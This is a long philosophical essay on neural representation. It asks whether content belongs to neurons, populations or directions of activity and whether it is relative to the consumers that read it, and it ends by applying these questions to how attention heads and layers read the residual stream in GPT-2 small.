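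The history also distinguishes colour from features that have never been useful. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) recorded 691 prefrontal neurons while monkeys judged whether two displays had the same number of dots. They used two sets of displays that differed in features that were never relevant to the task, such as the total area of the dots. A decoder could recover the number of dots from the neurons but not which set a display came from. Even if it had identified the set, the area signal would have no content under a theory based on learned use, whereas the monkeys in Mante's task had earned many rewards by using colour.

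On Shea's theory, the answer depends on how we count tasks. Burnston explains in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* that Shea treats representations as contributing to the steps of an algorithm. If the monkey has one task, "report whichever variable the cue indicates", then colour is one of the options the algorithm selects from on every trial, so the colour signal keeps its content. If judging motion and judging colour are separate tasks, colour plays no part in explaining success at judging motion.

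The historical answer seems better for an animal that regularly switches. It explains why the activity can guide a choice on the next colour trial without the animal relearning what the activity indicates. A particular motion choice still has to be explained by current use, because a state can have a content that doesn't affect what the animal does next. The historical answer is less clear if the animal stops switching. If a monkey did only the motion task for years, a theory based on recent successes would imply that the colour content eventually disappears, but not when.

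Another consumer might use the colour signal while the choice circuit ignores it. If so, the neurons would still represent colour even on a theory that ties content to current use, though they would represent it for that other consumer.

Learning could be such a consumer in Tafazoli's experiment, where the monkeys had to work out the rule from their rewards. Suppose a monkey thinks it is doing the shape task, sees a red bunny, looks to the upper left and gets no reward. If it registered that the object was red, it can infer that the rule may now be colour, since the colour rule requires a look to the lower right for red. A green bunny would not have helped it tell the rules apart, because both require a look to the upper left. The monkey therefore needs colour information even while choosing by shape, though it might get this from the visual cortex rather than from the weakened prefrontal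 signal.

Mante's monkeys had a cue on every trial, so they didn't need colour for this purpose when judging motion. The frontal eye field sends signals to many other areas, but the recordings don't show whether any of those areas used the colour signal on those trials.

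## What carries the content: a neuron, a population or a direction of activity

Because n₁ responds equally to motion (X) and colour (Y), a linear readout of n₁ alone would give the eye circuit and the food circuit the same equal mixture of the two. Each circuit would multiply n₁'s firing rate by its own weight, w for the first and v for the second, so the second circuit's total would always be v/w times the first's. The totals could differ in scale, and in sign if only one weight were negative, but n₁ by itself could not represent motion for one circuit and colour for the other.

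The stimuli that a target fires for also depend on its threshold. Let X be 1 for dots drifting right and −1 for left, and let Y be 1 for red and −1 for green. Then n₁ is 1 for red dots drifting right, −1 for green dots drifting left, and 0 in the other two cases. A target with a weight of 1 fires only for "right and red" if its threshold is ½, and for "right or red" if its threshold is −½. With a weight of −1, the same thresholds give "left and green" and "left or green". No readout of n₁ alone, even a nonlinear one, can fire for all rightward dots and no leftward ones, because n₁ is 0 both for green dots drifting right and for red dots drifting left.

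### What the other neurons add

Targets respond to different variables because they combine n₁ with n₂ in different ways:

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)X + ½(w₁ − w₂)Y

If w₁ stays at 1 while w₂ rises from −1 to 1, the total changes from Y, through the average of X and Y, to X.

A neuron can even be essential for reading out a variable that it doesn't respond to. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a signal s and a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

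x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Both channels get weights of the same size, although the second contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. Likewise, if x₁ and x₂ were firing rates, the second neuron would help a target follow s only by cancelling d.

A neuron's contribution therefore depends on the readout, while patterns across both neurons carry contents such as "X is 1" and "Y is −1".

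A single neuron can still carry a complete content in other cases. Suppose a third target receives input only from n₁ and controls when the animal approaches something, and approaching has been beneficial in the past when the average of X and Y was high. For that target, n₁ represents the average. The neuron would then be a whole vehicle for this target and part of a vehicle for the other two.

### One vehicle for each direction

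If patterns carry the contents, the apparent relativity may come from counting two vehicles as one. The pair's position along the diagonal (1, 1) is a physical fact about the two neurons, and so is its position along (1, −1). We could treat these positions as two vehicles, one that represents X and one that represents Y. If noise moves the pair from (0, 1) to (½, 1½), the first vehicle misrepresents X, while the second still represents Y correctly. We would not need to add "for the eye circuit" or "for the food circuit", since each vehicle has only one content.

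Hacohen and Vishne treat the whole prefrontal population in Mante's dot-motion experiment as one vehicle with two contents, because the same set of firing rates carries information about both motion and colour. On their view, a coding direction helps to single out one of the contents but isn't a separate vehicle.

Counting each direction as a vehicle works neatly for n₁ and n₂ because their coding directions meet at a right angle. Suppose instead that two neurons have the rates m₁ = X + Y and m₂ = Y, like the two channels above. A change in X moves the activity along (1, 0), and a change in Y moves it along (1, 1), so the two coding directions are only 45 degrees apart. An eye circuit can still recover X as m₁ − m₂, and a food circuit can recover Y as m₂. If X = 1 and Y = −1, noise has these effects:

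| Noise | State (m₁, m₂) | Eye circuit (correct value 1) | Food circuit (correct value −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Adds 1 to m₁ | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Adds 1 to both | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to m₂ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show that each circuit can go wrong without the other. One variable can therefore be misrepresented while the other is represented correctly as long as the two coding directions differ, even if they are not at right angles. Hacohen and Vishne consider right angles important because they allow this kind of error.

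The first row raises a problem for treating directions as vehicles. X is 1, but the position along X's coding direction is m₁, which is 0. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the activation pattern for X, which shows how X appears in the activity, is (1, 0), and the extraction filter, which contains the weights that recover X, is (1, −1). The pattern and the filter have the same direction for n₁ and n₂ but not here, so "the direction that carries X" could mean either. The filter is the better candidate, because its value is correct whenever the eye circuit receives the right information. But the filter consists of the eye circuit's weights, so identifying the vehicle this way already refers to the consumer.

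Noise can make the filter differ from the pattern even when there is only one variable. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so the second channel helps correct the noise in the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and combining the two channels with weights of 1 and 2 raises it to 0.92.

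If each readout feeds a separate target and the activity is at (0.5, −0.5), the first target gets 0.5, which indicates the first condition, and the second gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which indicates the other condition. Both targets are supposed to track the same variable, which has a single activation pattern, (1, 0), yet the same state causes an error in only one of them. So if the activation pattern is the vehicle, its content is still relative to a consumer. Avoiding this requires counting two vehicles for one variable, one for each set of weights.

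### The same direction for different ends

Two consumers could also have the same weights but depend on different facts. Let X now be an object's speed, and let two circuits both compute n₁ + n₂. One makes the eyes follow the object. The other makes the animal flee if the total exceeds 1, which has saved its life because objects moving that fast were often predators. If a leaf blows past at a speed of 2, the eyes follow it correctly, but the animal also flees, although there is no predator. On Millikan's theory, the state "2" is true for the eye circuit, since the speed is 2, and false for the escape circuit, since its past successes required a predator. The same direction has both contents, so content still depends on the consumer even if directions carry it.

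A theory that favours common contents can avoid this result. On such a theory, the sum could represent speed for both circuits, and the escape circuit would have learned to treat speed as a sign of danger. Shea takes this approach to the signal for number, which he says means "five items" whatever a person then does with it. Similarly, Tafazoli's monkeys used one direction of activity for colour to make different eye movements in two tasks, but colour was the relevant fact in both. Content remains relative to the consumer only if the two consumers' successes depend on different facts and the theory includes those facts in the content.

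If directions of activity that no target reads also counted as vehicles, two neurons would carry infinitely many contents, most of them useless to the animal. Restricting vehicles to the directions that a target reads makes their number depend on the consumers. On that view, Hennig's monkeys gained new vehicles when they learned to steer the cursor with new dimensions of their activity.

The philosopher Caitlin Mace favours a condition of this second kind. In a reply to a reader of her 2026 post, *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, she describes neural representations as having properties that a downstream area is sensitive to and uses to determine a response. Position along a direction that no downstream area reads has no such role, so on this view it isn't a representation.

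When consumers read out different directions of activity, we can describe the same facts in two ways. We can say that the population is one vehicle whose content depends on the consumer, or that each consumer's readout picks out its own vehicle with a single content. Both descriptions require facts about the consumers.

### Shea's three vehicles

Shea and Daniel Burnston disagree about how to count the vehicles in Mante's experiment. Shea describes the prefrontal system as starting with two vehicles. One represents the context, meaning whether motion or colour will earn the reward. The other, the input vehicle, has one dimension for motion and one for colour. Processing then keeps the dimension that the context makes relevant and collapses the other. This turns the input vehicle into a third vehicle, which has only one dimension and directs the eyes left or right.

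The division matters to Shea because many procedures could lead from the same dots to the same eye movements. If representations are real, there must be a fact about which procedure the brain uses, and the vehicles and the causal steps between them are supposed to determine which one.

Burnston calls this kind of view "algorithmic homuncularism", after the idea of small agents in the brain that each do part of a job. He attributes two commitments to it, that each content in the procedure has its own separate physical part and that each step corresponds to a causal relation between those parts. He accepts Shea's view that representations need real physical vehicles and that contents depend on tasks, but rejects both commitments.

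Burnston's first objection concerns space. Most of the recorded cells responded to several of the task's variables, so no group of cells belongs to motion, colour or context alone. The activity therefore gives no more reason to count one input vehicle with two dimensions and a separate context vehicle than to count three vehicles with one dimension each, or one vehicle with three. He adds that the analysis describes every state by its place in a space built from the whole population's activity.

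The mixed cells are better evidence for this than the principal component analysis, which can combine unrelated neurons. If one neuron responded only to motion and another only to colour, and the experimenter usually showed red dots drifting right and green dots drifting left, the first component would be the sum of their rates, even though the neurons would still be two separate parts.

Burnston's second objection is that there is no clear boundary between stages. For one content to turn into another, there should be a time when the first is present and the second is not, but the population has some position along the motion, colour, context and choice directions at every moment. This objection is less convincing, because having a position along a direction doesn't mean that the system is using it. The position on the choice direction comes to distinguish left from right only gradually,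 so input and choice overlap but still occur in order.

### Choosing between pictures

Burnston supports his case with experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in choosing between rewards. In one model of this area, cells at one stage represent the value of each option, and cells at a later stage use those signals to compute the value of the option the animal chooses.

Hunt and colleagues tested this while monkeys chose between options that differed in value and in drawbacks, such as a delay before the reward. They recorded single cells and local field potentials, the summed electrical activity of many cells. One principal component of the field potentials tracked how quickly activity rose during a trial, and activity rose faster when the options were valuable. Once the researchers accounted for this component, the chosen value explained no further variation in the cells'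 firing, but the signals for the values of particular options remained. They concluded that the chosen-value signal was a by-product of how fast the whole population moved towards a decision.

In the other experiment, Rich and Wallis taught monkeys the rewards that went with four pictures, then let them choose between two at a time. Using a decoder, they found that the population alternated between representing the values of the two available pictures and never represented the value of an unavailable one. It switched more often when the two values were close, and the monkeys took longer to choose on those trials.

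Burnston takes both results as evidence against separate stages. The first does count against a separate stage for the chosen value. The second fits his view less well. The same population carries both values, which is evidence against separate places for them, but the values appear at different times, as they would in a procedure that considers one option and then the other.

### Three replies on Shea's behalf

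Shea defends the division by arguing that if we treated context and input as a single vehicle, we would leave unexplained an important part of how the system performs the task. Burnston replies that this shows at most that the division is useful to researchers, since the activity could match the contents of a procedure without having a separate part for each.

The division is useful, but it also reflects a causal difference between context and input. In the model where n₁ stores the choice, the cue reverses the effect of n₂ on n₁, so it determines whether motion or colour changes the choice. Neither motion nor colour changes what the cue does. This difference would remain even if the same cells carried both context and input. It gives Shea a reason to treat context separately, but no reason to count motion and colour as one vehicle instead of two.

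The method of analysis also affects how separate the variables look. Regression methods like Mante's assign the variables to directions at right angles and leave out their effects on one another. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* uses a model in which the task variables interact through recurrent connections. Its results in trained artificial networks suggested that an inhibitory mechanism selects the relevant input. Earlier regression analyses had suggested that neither such networks nor prefrontal cortex suppressed irrelevant signals much. A circuit whose variables interact fits Shea's description better than a set of independent directions does, although the variables may still share neurons.

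A second reply is that some indeterminacy is harmless. Shea accepts this for content: if two descriptions of what a vehicle represents explain the behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which is correct. Burnston answers that his objection is about the vehicles. Shea can leave a vehicle's exact content open only if there is already a fact about what the vehicle is.

Finally, Shea could treat the whole prefrontal population as one step in a larger procedure. Earlier areas would represent the dots and the cue, and prefrontal cortex would turn these into a choice without any representational steps of its own. Burnston thinks this gives up too much, since Shea introduced representations to explain how such processing works. He also expects the same problem at this higher level, because neurons in many other areas have mixed selectivity too.

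The mouse recordings by Posani and colleagues support that second point for most of the cortex, but less so for the primary sensory areas, where they found groups of specialised neurons. Shea's strategy may therefore work for some inputs to a decision but fail for later stages.

### Vehicles as distinct effects

On Burnston's alternative, a neural system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changing each corresponding variable affects the system's dynamics differently, and those effects lead the system to fulfil a task function. The vehicles can share all their neurons. In Mante's experiment, motion and colour shift neural activity in different directions, and the cue changes which of them affects the choice, so each has its own vehicle.

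This definition rightly allows coding directions that aren't at right angles, since their effects are still distinct, and excludes directions whose activity contributes nothing to any task. But it doesn't settle whether the escape circuit's signal means "fast" or "predator", because a predator affects the sum only through its speed.

What counts as a vehicle also depends on the choice of variables. Let Z be the average of X and Y, and D half their difference. Then n₁ = Z and n₂ = D. A change in Z affects only n₁, a change in D affects only n₂, and both effects help the eye and food circuits succeed. By Burnston's two conditions, the single neurons would be vehicles for Z and D, just as the diagonals are for X and Y. To justify preferring X and Y, we have to appeal to the circuits' jobs, one of which depends on X and the other on Y. Burnston agrees that researchers can't find the relevant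 patterns without knowing the task, so he could accept this addition. It makes the count of vehicles depend on what the circuits use the activity for.

In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that neither Shea nor Burnston has shown that the vehicles of content are real. To show this, researchers would have to find the same vehicle again at another time, in another brain or with another tool, and they have no agreed standard for what counts as the same. The vehicle could be a neuron, a population, a train of spikes or an average firing rate. Neuroscientists smooth or average the activity until the patterns match. Mace thinks this is good enough for research, but smoothing and averaging may group patterns that the brain treats differently, or ignore details that the brain uses.

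Directions of activity are open to this objection because no two brains have the same neurons, so researchers can't look for the same list of weights in each. Matching directions by how a consumer uses them partly answers the objection. The eye circuit treats (0, 1) and (½, ½) as the same signal because both add up to 1, but the food circuit treats them as different signals. A corresponding direction in another animal would be one that its own eye circuit uses in the same way. Applying this to real brains would require measuring what the target cells respond to, which the recordings from Mante's monkeys don't show.

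## The objection that representing is exclusive

Hacohen and Vishne agree that a population such as n₁ and n₂ can have several contents. But they think this shows that content depends partly on what researchers are interested in. If they are right, the eye and food circuits can't fix the contents "X is 1" and "Y is −1" by themselves.

Some things, such as fuel gauges, have content because people design and read them. Naturalistic theories hold that neural signals are different, and that natural facts such as causes, functions and effects on consumers determine their content. Pragmatic theories hold that researchers' interests also help determine it. Hacohen and Vishne defend a pragmatic theory, but only for the representations that neuroscientists describe. They leave open whether thoughts have content independently of anyone's interests.

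Their argument runs as follows:

1. Neuroscientists assign several contents to the same population state.
2. Representing is exclusive, so to represent X is to represent only X.
3. A state can therefore have two contents only if it has each one relative to something different.
4. Nature provides things that could play this role, such as functions and consumers, but it doesn't single one out.
5. Researchers do single one out when they focus on one function or consumer at a time.
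6. Their focus therefore helps to constitute the content.

Hacohen and Vishne compare representing with marriage. Friendship isn't exclusive, because you can have more than one friend. Marriage is exclusive in most countries, but someone could still have two spouses if one country recognised only the first marriage and another only the second. Each marriage would be exclusive under the law of the country that recognised it.

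### One content, or exact contents

The first premise fits how neuroscientists write. Mante and colleagues, for example, reported that one prefrontal population carried both motion and colour. Someone could reject the premise by treating each direction of activity as a separate vehicle, but would still need the consumers to determine which directions are vehicles.

The premise that representing is exclusive is more doubtful. Hacohen and Vishne support it partly by appealing to error. If a high firing rate represents red, then a high rate when nothing is red is a misrepresentation. So a claim that the neuron represents red is also a claim about how its firing relates to everything that isn't red.

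Hacohen and Vishne also point out that a state with the content "red or moving left" doesn't have the content "red". If the stimulus is green and moving left, "red or moving left" is true and "red" is false. Ordinary properties behave differently, since anything that is red is also red or moving left. They conclude that a state with either content lacks the other. They allow a state's content to be a disjunction or a conjunction, as long as it is the state's only content.

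Neuroscientists may not use the word "represent" so strictly. Hacohen and Vishne themselves cite a 2023 study by Favela and Machery, which suggests that neuroscientists don't necessarily treat being about something as the defining property of representation. Pohl and colleagues likewise allow that a response can be highly sensitive to motion even if colour also affects it. This weakens an argument that starts from what neuroscientists say, though it doesn't refute a philosophical claim about representation.

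A further objection, which none of these authors raises, is that the appeals to error and to disjunctions show only that each content is exact. Suppose again that X = 1 and Y = −1, and that noise has moved the pair to (0.5, 1.5). The content "X is 2" is then false, but "Y is −1" is true. The error about X doesn't make the state wrong about Y or prevent it from being about Y.

Promises can be exact without being exclusive. A promise to visit on Monday isn't a promise to visit on Monday or Tuesday, because a visit on Tuesday would keep only the second promise. But if one friend asks you to visit on Monday and another asks you to bring a cake, you can make both promises with a single nod. Each has exact conditions for keeping it, and you can keep one and break the other.

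### Several norms for one state

Bergman (2021) makes a more systematic case for allowing several contents in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, using the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. When past frogs succeeded, the thing they snapped at was small, dark and moving, it was a fly, and it was food. Each condition sets a norm for the frog's signal, in the sense that the signal resembles its successful predecessors in that respect only if the condition holds. Millikan and Neander don't dispute that these norms exist, but they disagree about which one is the content. Bergman proposes that all of them are.

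Philosophers have described other states with two contents. Besides Millikan's hen, whose call both describes and instructs, Bergman cites Gunnar Björnsson's account of judgements about what is likely. On that account, the judgement that rain is likely has both the content that it will rain and the content that the person's evidence supports rain. If the evidence supports rain but it stays dry, the first content is false and the second is true.

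In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) considers the objection that truth is all or nothing, so a representation can't be correct in one respect and incorrect in another. Bergman replies that truth may belong to contents and not to the states that carry them. When a pellet sets off a frog's signal, the signal has the true content "there is a small, dark, moving thing" and the false content "there is a fly". On this view, not every signal is simply true or false, but we can still say exactly what went wrong.

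On the simplest form of Bergman's proposal, a state has every content that must be true for it to relate to the world as it did in past successes. If those include the successes of both circuits, the noisy pair has at least four contents at once: "X is 2", "Y is −1", their conjunction and their disjunction. This contradicts Hacohen and Vishne, who hold that a state with one of these contents can't have any of the others. The rate of n₁ alone has fewer contents, because a rate of 0.5 is normal only if X and Y sum to 1. If n₁ counts as a representation by itself, it represents their sum but neither variable separately.

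A signal can still have a single content. Bergman argues that human beliefs do because people use a belief in many ways, all of which normally depend on the same condition. However someone uses the belief that a shop is open, it normally helps only if the shop is open. The eye and food circuits share no such condition, since one depends on X and the other on Y.

Bergman's account works best with one consumer. The frog's contents all come from one explanation of why snapping succeeded, so they can all be true together. Bergman relies on this when arguing that several contents explain behaviour better than one. With two consumers, the contents may conflict. Suppose an animal has a signal for rustling in the grass, and half the rustles come from predators and half from prey. One circuit readies the legs for escape, which has helped when a predator made the noise. Another readies the animal to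 pounce, which has helped when prey made it. A bare list of contents would include both "a predator made that noise" and "prey made that noise", which can't both be true of the same rustle. Adding "for the escape circuit" and "for the pouncing circuit" shows which content explains which preparation.

### Whether someone has to choose the consumer

Hacohen and Vishne anticipate the reply that natural facts can separate the contents. Two functions could come from two histories of selection, or a signal could have two effects downstream. A state might then represent X relative to one function and Y relative to the other, without a researcher's involvement. They answer that "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations". Both functions occur together in nature, so to say that the state represents X, we have to consider one function and leave out the other, which they think nothing in nature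 justifies. Separate histories don't help, because attending to only one of them is also a choice.

*A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* had already made content relative to consumers in 2009. On such a view, "the pair represents X for the eye circuit" describes a relation between a state, a content and a consumer. It holds at the same time as "the pair represents Y for the food circuit".

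Neither that view nor Bergman's was a response to Hacohen and Vishne, but their answer seems to fail for relations of this kind. Chocolate is food for people and poison for dogs, and nobody has to ignore the dogs to make it food for people. Someone who asks whether chocolate is poisonous needs to say for whom. That person's interests determine which fact is relevant, but not what chocolate does to a dog. Similarly, a researcher's interests determine whether a paper about n₁ and n₂ mentions the eye circuit, but not what that circuit needs to succeed.

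Hacohen and Vishne use the marriage example to argue that considering two consumers together would destroy both contents. If the two countries united into one that allowed only one spouse, neither marriage would be valid there. But uniting the countries replaces their laws, whereas considering them together leaves both sets of laws in force. Considering two consumers of a neural population together likewise changes neither consumer. The neural equivalent of a union would be a change in the animal, such as the two circuits starting to learn from a single reward that depends on both, and a joint content would then be more plausible.

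Hacohen and Vishne's own solution also depends on relations of the kind they reject. Suppose one researcher studies the eye circuit while another studies the food circuit. Hacohen and Vishne would say that the population represents X relative to the first researcher's focus and Y relative to the second's. But both researchers exist, and nothing in the world singles out either one. If the state can have a content relative to one researcher even though the other exists, it should be able to have a content relative to one circuit even though the other exists. Adding a third person to choose between the researchers would only raise the same problem again.

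Defenders of the objection could insist that "represents" must name a relation between only two things, a state and its content. The relation that includes a consumer would then need another name, but it would still explain why noise made the eyes miss and left the choice of food unaffected. They also describe original content as intrinsic to its vehicle, which content relative to a consumer is not. But theories that base content on a signal's history or effects don't make it intrinsic in that sense either. They require instead that content not depend on an observer.

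Researchers' interests might still matter when we count consumers. If no fact determined whether the consumer was a cell, a brain area or the whole animal, the choice might depend on what a researcher wanted to explain, as Baker and colleagues allow. That would be a better argument for a pragmatic theory, and it would not require representing to be exclusive.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan reaches a pragmatic view without relying on exclusivity. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she argues that natural relations such as causes and functions leave content undecided, and that researchers settle it according to what they want to explain. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment may say that its signal represents a fly, while someone studying how its visual system works may prefer "small, dark, moving thing".

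Egan separates the scientific theory of a mechanism from what she calls an intentional gloss, an informal description of the mechanism in terms of what it represents. The theory covers the mathematical function the mechanism computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and how internal states normally correlate with the environment. She thinks the theory is enough to explain when the animal succeeds or fails. The gloss connects the theory to the ability researchers set out to explain, such as seeing where things are, and helps them keep track of the processing.

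The theory would attribute the eyes' mistake to the noisy pair's sum, which normally equals X but is now too high. A researcher might add that the pair misrepresents motion, while a colleague who studies food choice might say that the same state represents colour correctly. Neither description would be part of the theory. Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that a neural state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to such a gloss.

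Egan also assigns mathematical contents, which are the numbers that go into or come out of a computation. The rate of n₁ represents the first number in both the circuit that adds n₂ and the one that subtracts it. On her view n₁ therefore has the same mathematical content for both targets, and only the gloss mentions motion or colour.

She thinks the vehicles are real and have real effects, so she doesn't treat representations as fictions. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that she can be both a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. To find a vehicle, experimenters look for activity that correlates with something they take to be its content, such as the onset of a cue. They then revise the proposed vehicle and content together, and may switch from firing rates to spike timing or from single cells to populations. Mace and Roskies argue that if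 researchers can't identify the vehicles without assigning contents, those contents belong in the theory.

Egan gave a partial answer when a reader of her summary raised a similar worry. She agreed that researchers start from an ability described in terms of representation, but denied that the finished explanation has to use such terms. Mace and Roskies accept that a complete theory might do without content, but think this ignores how scientists build the theory. Their criticism is strongest where nobody knows the targets' weights. A researcher who could measure the eye circuit's weights of 1 and 1 would find the direction it reads without first assuming that the pair represents motion.

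Rejecting exclusivity therefore doesn't refute Egan. She could say that even within the food circuit, a researcher's interests settle whether the signal means "green" or "unripe". Bergman accepts that interests explain why a researcher mentions one content and not another, but holds that the state has all of them whichever one the researcher picks.

### What other parts of the brain can decode

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues, against Egan, that content is sometimes part of the scientific explanation. Heemskerk accepts two of Egan's requirements. Scientists must use content to distinguish kinds of neural state, so that a change of content changes what the system does or how it does it. A natural relation must also determine the content, though it can leave some harmless vagueness.

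Heemskerk's example is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of macaque cells that respond to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape, such as the height of the eyes and the width of the face, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell's response followed a weighted sum of these numbers. Some cells followed mainly shape and others mainly appearance, but both kinds performed the same type of calculation. Both brain areas in the study contained both kinds, so location didn't fully separate them either. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguished the cells by their content.

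The two kinds of cell have different weights, so Egan could reply that a more detailed mathematical description distinguishes them. Heemskerk answers that the weights would be arbitrary numbers if we didn't mention the features of faces that they apply to. Egan could then add those features to her account of how the cells correlate with the environment. Heemskerk objects that correlation is too broad, because faces usually come with hands, but hands play no part in recognising a face.

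Heemskerk narrows the possible contents to those that the system can detect and later parts of the brain can decode. If a neuron fires faster for blue than for green but its targets can't register the difference, the neuron doesn't represent that difference, even though an experimenter could decode it.

Chang and Tsao used the activity of about 200 cells to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the faces that the monkeys saw. This shows that a linear readout could recover the faces, but it doesn't establish what the brain decodes. They suggested that the brain might use the same method, but Heemskerk acknowledges that this needs further testing.

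For n₁ and n₂, this limit excludes combinations such as X + 2Y, which an experimenter could recover but neither circuit computes. It allows X, which the eye circuit can decode, and Y, which the food circuit can decode. Neither X nor Y can be the content of n₁ alone, because both circuits also need n₂.

Heemskerk's account doesn't settle whether "the system" means each circuit or the whole brain. The pair represents both X and Y if it means the whole brain, but has one content for each circuit if it means each circuit. Hacohen and Vishne agree that natural facts supply the possible contents, so they could accept these limits and still argue that a researcher has to choose between X and Y. A full answer to them therefore also needs the relation between a state, a content and a consumer.

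Heemskerk's test for a change of content gives some support to treating the circuits separately. Suppose the eye circuit's weights changed from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1, and the animal learned to look at things according to their colour. Eye movements would then succeed under different conditions, but the food circuit would still choose food as before. If the pair had a content only for the whole brain, it would be hard to say that the signal's meaning had changed for one circuit and not for the other.

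## How heads and layers read from a transformer's shared stream

In a transformer, unlike in most brains, researchers can look up every weight, calculate which directions of activity a component reads, and test the result by changing the network.

A transformer predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. This list is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream is the sum of the original list and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

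In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these experiments use, the stream has 768 numbers for each token. Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward layer of 3,072 neurons, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last token's stream into a score for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

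An attention head reads the stream through three matrices. If xᵢ is the stream at token i, the head computes a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ there. At token i and every earlier token j, it also computes a key kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. It then combines them:

score of token j: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √h

attention to token j: Aᵢⱼ = softmax of the scores

output added to xᵢ: W_O (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ)

Here h is the number of entries in a query, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies from there. An earlier component can therefore influence a head in separate ways, depending on which of the three matrices reads its output.

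Each row of these matrices is a linear readout, like the eye circuit's sum and the food circuit's difference. GPT-2 small has 27,648 such rows in its heads, and each of its 36,864 feed-forward neurons also has its own weights.

### One written direction and three readers

Suppose that a stream has only three numbers per token, and that an early layer marks people's names by adding 2 × (1, 1, 0). At the token "Mary", this changes the stream from (1, 0, 2) to (3, 2, 2). Three later components read it with different weights:

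| Reader | Weights | Readout before | Readout after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| Opposed | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | −5 | −4 |
| Blind | (1, −1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The blind reader has nonzero weights on both of the numbers that changed, but the two changes cancel. We can predict the effects without running the network by multiplying each reader's weights by the written direction and adding up the products, which gives 2, −2 and 0. Elhage and colleagues call such results virtual weights, because they act like direct connections between components that may be many layers apart.

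The effect of the change depends on which matrix the weights that read it belong to. Suppose each set of weights is the key matrix of a different head, the query is 1, and each head divides its attention equally between "Mary" and one other token before the name is marked. After the name is marked, the aligned head gives "Mary" 98% of its attention, the opposed head 2%, and the blind head still 50%.

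If the weights (1, 1, 0) belong to a fourth head's value matrix instead, the mark changes what that head copies, not where it attends. If the head gives "Mary" half its attention, the mark raises the number it copies by 2. The same direction can thus affect where one head attends and what another head copies.

### Where linearity fails

Virtual weights describe the network exactly only if everything between writer and reader is linear. Normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues mostly set aside, isn't linear. It rescales the stream before each component reads it, in a simple version by dividing the stream by its length. At "Mary", the length rises from √5 to √17, so the blind reader's result falls from 3/√5 ≈ 1.34 to 3/√17 ≈ 0.73. A change in a direction that a component doesn't read can therefore weaken everything it reads.

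Softmax is another exception, because a head's attention across all tokens must add up to 1. The first increase of 4 in the score raised the aligned head's attention to "Mary" from 50% to 98%, but a second increase of 4 would raise it by less than two percentage points. A higher score for the other token would also lower the attention to "Mary", even if the stream at "Mary" stayed the same.

The feed-forward neurons apply an activation function to their weighted sums, and a common choice turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron with the opposed weights would then output 0 both before and after the mark, since −1 and −5 are both negative. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function with a similar effect.)

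### More features than dimensions

The closest counterpart to mixed selectivity in these networks is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give one likely reason as superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. The stream has a similar shortage of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The directions written to the stream therefore cannot all be at right angles, so a reader of one also picks up a little of others. In the three-number stream, for example, a feature written along (0, 1, 1) would also affect the aligned reader. The overlap can be small in a stream with hundreds of dimensions,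 and it does little harm if few features are active at once. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to express the activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

### Channels between heads

Much of the evidence about which heads read from which comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that one group of heads detects the repeated name, a second group (the inhibition heads) reads that signal, and a third (the mover heads) copies a name to the output. The inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from "John".

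Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these connections in the weights. They started with a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced for a writer's matrix W and a reader's matrix R:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single written direction and a single reader, C is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The aligned and opposed readers therefore both score 1, and the blind reader scores 0. C measures how strongly a component reads a direction but not the sign with which it reads it.

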